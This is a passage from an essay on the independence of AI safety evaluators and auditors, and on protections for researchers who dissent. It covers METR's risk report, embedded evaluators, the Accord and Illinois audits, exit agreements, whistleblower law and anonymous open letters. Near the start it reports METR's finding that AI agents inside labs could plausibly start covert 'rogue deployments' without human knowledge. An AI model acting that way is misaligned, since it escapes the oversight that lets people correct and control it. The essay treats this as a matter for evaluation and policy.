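A Gujarat factory that failed to submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity. It could choose its auditor but couldn't go without one. Frontier labs have mostly been free to go without an evaluator, which gives them power even over one that refuses their money.

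METR has been unusually open about separating payment from judgement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down.

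The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But each could withdraw for any reason at any point before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal the withdrawal. Each could also remove private information about itself. METR noted a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

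Letting labs withdraw silently from an evaluation can mislead readers, much as a lab's uneven review of its own researchers' papers can. Suppose evaluators review 100 labs and find serious problems at 30, and half of those 30 withdraw. Readers will see 85 reviews, 15 of which report serious problems, and will conclude that 18% of labs have them when the true figure is 30%. Four companies stayed in METR's report to the end, and readers have no way of knowing whether any others withdrew.

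METR had taken no money from the companies, but it also says that the need for good relationships with them affected its decisions. This was one reason it offered the silent exit and objected to relatively few of the companies' removals. METR says it also influenced decisions such as avoiding comparisons between companies and sometimes leaving out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful evaluator might have dropped such a claim anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions.

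Access also limits what evaluators can find out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that companies often give evaluators limited access, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of private information by auditors.

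Giving evaluators more access would improve their evaluations, but it may also make them more dependent on the labs they evaluate. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers could arise while a company is using a model internally, and because the risk depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model. It argues that evaluators need to observe from inside the company. But an evaluator that has spent a year learning one lab's systems has far more to lose if the lab sends it away than one that tests a finished model from its own office.

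In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's pledge two months earlier to give evaluators the same access as employees. The pledge was voluntary, so the evaluators could only complain. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

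Nuclear power has a version of embedding without this weakness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, and Bak-Coleman thinks the idea of embedded evaluators comes from this practice. The industry pays for most of the commission's budget, but this creates little dependence because the fees are compulsory and a plant can't stop paying over a bad report. Plants also can't choose their inspectors or refuse them entry, and the commission normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

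### When disclosure backfires

Evaluators that cannot avoid a conflict of interest usually disclose it so that readers can make allowances. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, showed how this can go wrong. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely.

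Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and on average they suggested about $16.50. Others earned more if the guess was high. They suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know how they were paid, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict subtracted more from the advice, about $6 instead of $3, but this didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with about $17 for guessers who didn't know, so disclosure left them further from the $16.50 suggested by advisers with no conflict.

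Cain and his colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after warning the listener. They may expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel that the warning frees them from having to be scrupulous. The first reason applies mostly to numbers that can be inflated, but the second might affect an evaluator writing about any subject.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after learning of the adviser's conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Readers of a published evaluation mostly decide in private, so the pressure should be greater on a lab's board that meets the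 evaluator in person.

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, and their advice was less biased as a result. Sah's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers worked under a strong norm of putting the client first, because it reminded them of that norm.

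AEF-1 may do most of its good before anyone reads the completed checklist. An evaluation group that knows it will have to publish a staff member's job talks with Anthropic has a reason to give the work to somebody else. That works only if the checklist covers job talks and the group has somebody else with the right skills. Once the report is out, readers can do little with the information, because they can't tell how much, if at all, to adjust the conclusions when one of several evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job.

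### Audits under the White House Accord and in Illinois

Outside checks on frontier labs are starting to become obligatory. In September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will pick their auditors before those standards are settled.

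Under the Accord, the company chooses the auditor and would ordinarily pay it. OpenAI has presented its agreements with the four embedded assessors as part of keeping its commitments. METR and Apollo may therefore do the same job on different terms, since METR takes no company money and Apollo usually charges. Both would still get their access through an agreement with the company, which could let that agreement lapse because the Accord is voluntary.

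Illinois has gone further with a law that Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Labs covered by the law will no longer be able to avoid an audit by refusing to cooperate, so auditors as a group will be in a stronger position than METR was in early 2026. But the developer must obtain the audit, so unless officials arrange otherwise, it will choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report in 2028 may then lose the 2029 contract to a competitor.

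That is how Gujarat's factories hired their auditors before the trial, and most of the world audits company accounts the same way. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress created a body to inspect and discipline auditors, but left companies paying for their own audits. Three former heads of the American securities regulator had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

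Illinois could still have developers pay for audits while copying the rest of the Gujarat trial. It would randomly assign auditors from an approved list at a fixed fee and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests. The repeat tests would be easier to start with than random assignment because there are so few qualified evaluators. They would also work under the Accord if the companies allowed a government body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to run them.

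## Protecting those who disagree

No matter how the field reforms its audits, most AI safety researchers will still depend on an employer or a grantmaker. Several measures try to make disagreement less risky within that arrangement, for example by limiting what the employer or grantmaker can take away or by hiding who disagreed.

### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, share-like units they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, who left in 2023, later said he had signed only to keep his equity.

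Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He expected to lose his OpenAI units, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth and which the press valued at about $1.7 million. Under the agreement's terms, he would lose them even if he never criticized OpenAI, because keeping them required giving up the freedom to do so.

Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, and released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

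The clause could silence people without OpenAI ever enforcing it. A 5% chance of losing $1.7 million is an expected loss of $85,000, which is a lot to pay for publishing a criticism. The secrecy did separate harm, because outsiders who noticed that few former employees complained did not know that a contract might explain it.

Two weeks after the release, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies for four commitments, which the database AI for Less Suffering summarises: no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, an anonymous way to report concerns, a culture that permits such criticism in public, and no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Kokotajlo and Hilton signed.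 Their release from the agreements may have helped, but the scandal had also given them an audience.

Anthropic included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, which give departing employees extra pay, and in some contracts outside the United States, but it never made vested equity depend on not criticizing the company. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing these terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention the terms. Former employees replied that the agreements had explicitly banned mentioning them, and that Anthropic had turned down at least one attempt to change the terms.

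Anthropic's terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's, because an employee who refused them lost only the bonus of severance pay, while one who refused OpenAI's could have lost years of earnings. But Anthropic's terms could mislead the public just as badly, because outsiders can't see a secret promise of silence, whatever the company paid for it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Ending these clauses protects people who have left, but not those who want to stay, because their employer can still dismiss them. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers,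 WSJ Reports* (2026). The company later called this a "significant breach of trust" and said the decision was unrelated to their raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) gives both sides' accounts).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during an investigation of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Company policy was changing during the investigation, and he says he tried to follow it as it stood at the time. Balesni was working with other labs on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, through access the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes.

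Both sides have an interest in their own version, and OpenAI did not say publicly what information had changed hands. But the effect on colleagues depends more on whether the rule was clear than on who is right. Colleagues can follow a clear rule and feel safe, but if the rule was unclear, a careful employee has to treat every call with an outside evaluator as a possible firing offence. The letter says that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and asks the company to write down how staff may work with outside organisations. That would take OpenAI very little effort, and would reassure staff even if the company stood by the dismissals.

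The three also feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to stop working with METR, and they urged the company to keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids companies that train the largest AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting certain dangers. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

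The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader and has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create federal protections for AI whistleblowers.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
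| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public |
| Proposed US federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers to the public, and security flaws | The company, federal agencies or Congress |

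SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The law strongly protects a safety engineer who tells the attorney general that a model poses such a risk. Its whistleblower protections don't cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties, though an older California law protects any employee who reports a crime or other breach of the law to the government.

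Legal protection also depends on whom a person tells. SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or to METR, so it would probably not have helped the three OpenAI researchers, who say they were doing their jobs rather than whistleblowing. The EU directive protects people who go public if an earlier report got no proper response or if the danger is imminent, but it is of little practical use to someone who works in San Francisco.

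Outside grantees have the least protection. Suppose a nonprofit researcher publishes an essay arguing that her funder's strategy is mistaken, and the funder declines to renew her grant. She isn't the funder's employee, she hasn't reported a crime, and the funder has no obligation to renew any grant. Even the EU's broad list of protected people wouldn't help her, because a mistaken strategy doesn't breach the AI Act.

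The same gap exists inside the labs. Whistleblower laws protect people who reveal facts, such as a concealed test result. But the doubts that matter most to a field's thinking are usually judgements, such as a belief that a popular research programme will fail, and the laws would not protect an employee for voicing one.

SB 53 reduces the need for whistleblowers in one respect by making the companies report critical safety incidents themselves. They have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

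### Signing without a name

People without legal protection can still stay anonymous. In July 2026, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 (24%) had not given their names.

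The statement's site later showed 1,171 signatories. It gives only the total and lists prominent people first. The top twenty are all named, so a casual visitor would think everyone was. Thirty-seven people had joined since the earlier count, too few to change the anonymous share much. If nobody altered an existing entry, that share was between 23% and 26%.

The 267 is not a reliable count of people who were afraid of their employers, because employees who signed this statement were agreeing with their employers. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and that Dario Amodei signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

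Some signers may have been hiding their names from other people. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI employee who signed openly and then felt the need to reassure "my accelerationist followers". Others may expect to work one day for a company or government that dislikes the statement, or may dislike publicity. Signers also don't always choose how they are listed. An OpenAI employee known online as roon gave a real name, but the organisers used the pseudonym because they thought it was cooler.

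In 2025, 149 employees of the US National Science Foundation signed a petition against the Trump administration's treatment of the agency, 48 of them by name, according to the earth science magazine Eos. The signers had reason to worry, because the Environmental Protection Agency had just put about 140 of its staff on leave for signing a similar letter.

| Statement | Signatories | Anonymous | How it stood with the employer |
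|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* (2024) | 13 | 6 (46%) | Criticised AI companies |
| National Science Foundation petition (2025) | 149 | 101 (68%) | Criticised the administration in charge |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | 1,134 | 267 (24%) | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

All four people who signed *A Right to Warn* while still working at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The groups are very different and one of them is tiny, but the pattern fits the idea that people are more likely to stay anonymous when they oppose their employer. If so, roughly a quarter might stay anonymous even when their employer approves.

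The copy of the list allows a better test because it gives employers even for anonymous signers. If people were hiding mainly from their employers, anonymity should be rarer at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had endorsed the statement, than at companies that had not. This comparison would still miss anyone too frightened to sign. Figures that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn's staff counts, suggest that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed by the first evening. Those who had not signed include people who disagreed, were busy or had never heard of the statement.

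The comments on the list are better evidence than the signatures that some lab employees can speak freely. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, under his own name, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Writing that is harder than only signing, though Scholz did it on a list with more than a thousand colleagues.

### What anonymity costs

An anonymous signature on a request loses little of its value, provided that somebody trustworthy has checked that the signer works where they claim to. The statement's influence comes from how many people signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A doubter who wrongly thought she was nearly alone can learn otherwise from 267 anonymous signatures as well as from 267 names, although she can't contact the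 anonymous signers.

Anonymity is a much bigger problem when somebody asserts a fact, because readers can't ask an unnamed witness how they know or whether they have a grudge. A journalist can check these things and vouch for the source, but readers then have to trust the journalist.

The details that make an account convincing also help identify its writer. Suppose a critic of a lab reveals that they worked on a monitoring team of 40, attended a certain meeting and argued against a release. If a quarter of the team attended and a fifth of those argued against the release, the lab can narrow the writer down to two people. In a field as small as AI safety, anonymity can therefore protect people who vote or answer surveys, but it offers almost no protection to someone who writes a long argument in a style colleagues would recognise.

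A survey can be designed to protect respondents even from the people running it. Suppose 200 employees are asked whether they think their company's safety plan is inadequate, and each first tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Because a yes may only reflect the coin toss, nobody can hold it against the person who gave it. If 130 people say yes, about 100 of them did so because they got heads. The other 30 are among the roughly 100 who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the staff think the plan is inadequate. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question that everyone answered honestly, and in this example the company would need more than four times as many employees to match that precision.

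### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Managers who want to hear objections sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member of the group whose task is to argue against the plan. This removes most of the danger of objecting, because nobody can blame the advocate for doing as they were told. It should also stop colleagues from wrongly inferring that the critic is disloyal. Fear of that inference keeps many committed members silent about their doubts.

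Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that pretending to disagree would work as well as sincere disagreement. She and her colleagues tested this in two 2001 papers, *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* and *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*. Small groups discussed a problem while one member argued for an unpopular position. In some groups that person seemed to believe it, while in others everyone knew that the experimenters had assigned the role.

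The dissenter who appeared sincere stimulated the group's thinking more than the devil's advocate did, and led people to produce more and better solutions. The devil's advocate tended to make people think of further arguments for what they already believed. Nemeth's team also varied what the group knew about the advocate's private opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than every version of the advocate, including one known to agree with the assigned position.

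One likely reason is that a person who risks disapproval to object shows that they take the objection seriously, so the others have to ask why. An advocate will object whatever anyone says, so a group can listen politely and move on. Kokotajlo's warnings about OpenAI drew attention partly because he had been ready to give up $1.7 million to be free to make them. Each protection for dissenters therefore removes some of the evidence that they are sincere. Protection is probably still worthwhile, because very few people will give up that much money, and a field needs to hear from the others too.

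These were short sessions among people with no jobs at stake, so they can't show how a research team behaves over years. An appointed critic may still be better than none. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together.

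Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, led by Evan Hubinger, is something between an appointed critic and a real one. It looks for ways the company's own safety methods could fail. People who choose that job presumably believe such failures are possible, and they can point to their job description when a colleague resents their findings. But Anthropic pays the team and can decide what it examines. The team's job also doesn't include asking whether Anthropic should be building frontier models, which is the question many of the company's critics care about most.

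### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, two researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea because he was tired of exchanges in which each side attacked the other's experiments and nobody learned anything.

One of the best examples was Kahneman's own. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023), they reported that happiness kept rising for most people but levelled off among the unhappiest fifth, so each had been partly right.

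The method protects a critic from being ignored, and from losing an argument because the other side chose the test. It also gives the critic a joint publication, which partly makes up for the goodwill lost by disagreeing. It works best when both sides can see the same data and neither needs anything from the other.

AI risk is a harder case. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

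The exercise did establish that the two groups were not simply misunderstanding each other. Their long-run forecasts were closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

The method can't do much for a researcher whose opponent is her funder. A junior grantee can hardly demand that a grantmaker spend three months designing a study with her, and she may not want to prove the grantmaker wrong. Two researchers who depend on the same donor could also collaborate fairly without ever testing an assumption they share with the donor. A grantmaker that wanted to find such assumptions would have to pay opponents from outside its circle.

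### Publishing the beliefs behind a decision

Richard Ngo, who blamed the field's problems on convenient reasoning that nobody dared to challenge, proposes that people whose decisions affect others publish the beliefs behind those decisions and say when the beliefs change. This norm needs no institution, and Ngo does not want a central body to judge these people. In *What just happened?* he asks individuals to demand honest public conversations about what went wrong, and to consider people's willingness to have those conversations when deciding whom to work for and whom to fund.

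Ngo gives an example of what happens without such a norm. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI while the company was building ever larger language models. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this strategy internally, but could find no public criticism from him in those years, only an endorsement of OpenAI's safety team. Others in the field then took the presence of a respected researcher as a point in the company's favour. Ngo admits it is normal not to criticise one's employer in public, but thinks leaders of a movement should hold themselves to a higher standard.

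The norm would also have helped with a dispute about Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz and others came away from conversations with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released a model that advanced that frontier. Some employees said that holding back had only ever been a loose strategy. Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing a paragraph on its policy in 2022. Because it had not, nobody could establish whether it had broken a promise, changed its mind or never promised anything.

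Joe Carlsmith comes close to following the norm. He published his estimate of the danger before he joined Anthropic, and he linked to an essay on his views about restraining AI development beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier*. If he later becomes more optimistic, readers can ask him what changed. The most useful version would include predictions with dates. An employee might write that she is joining a lab because she thinks there is a 70% chance it will publish a certain safety report by December, and that she will reconsider if it doesn't. Having written this down, she would find it harder to forget later that the report had mattered to her.

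That protects her from her own motivated reasoning and keeps others from misreading her silence, but it leaves her exposed to her employer, who now has a written record of her doubts. A lab's reviewers may also refuse to let her publish it. Someone who has already persuaded herself of a convenient belief can publish that belief sincerely.

Public commitments can also make people more stubborn. In the experiments on accountability, people who had already taken a position mostly looked for ways to defend it. The norm could therefore backfire unless readers give people credit for changing their minds, and journalists and rivals usually hold it against them.

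Ngo relies on people to enforce the norm by choosing whom to work with. A rich donor can refuse to fund a lab leader who won't explain what changed. A young researcher with one job offer can ask for the same explanation, but she will probably take the job whatever the answer.
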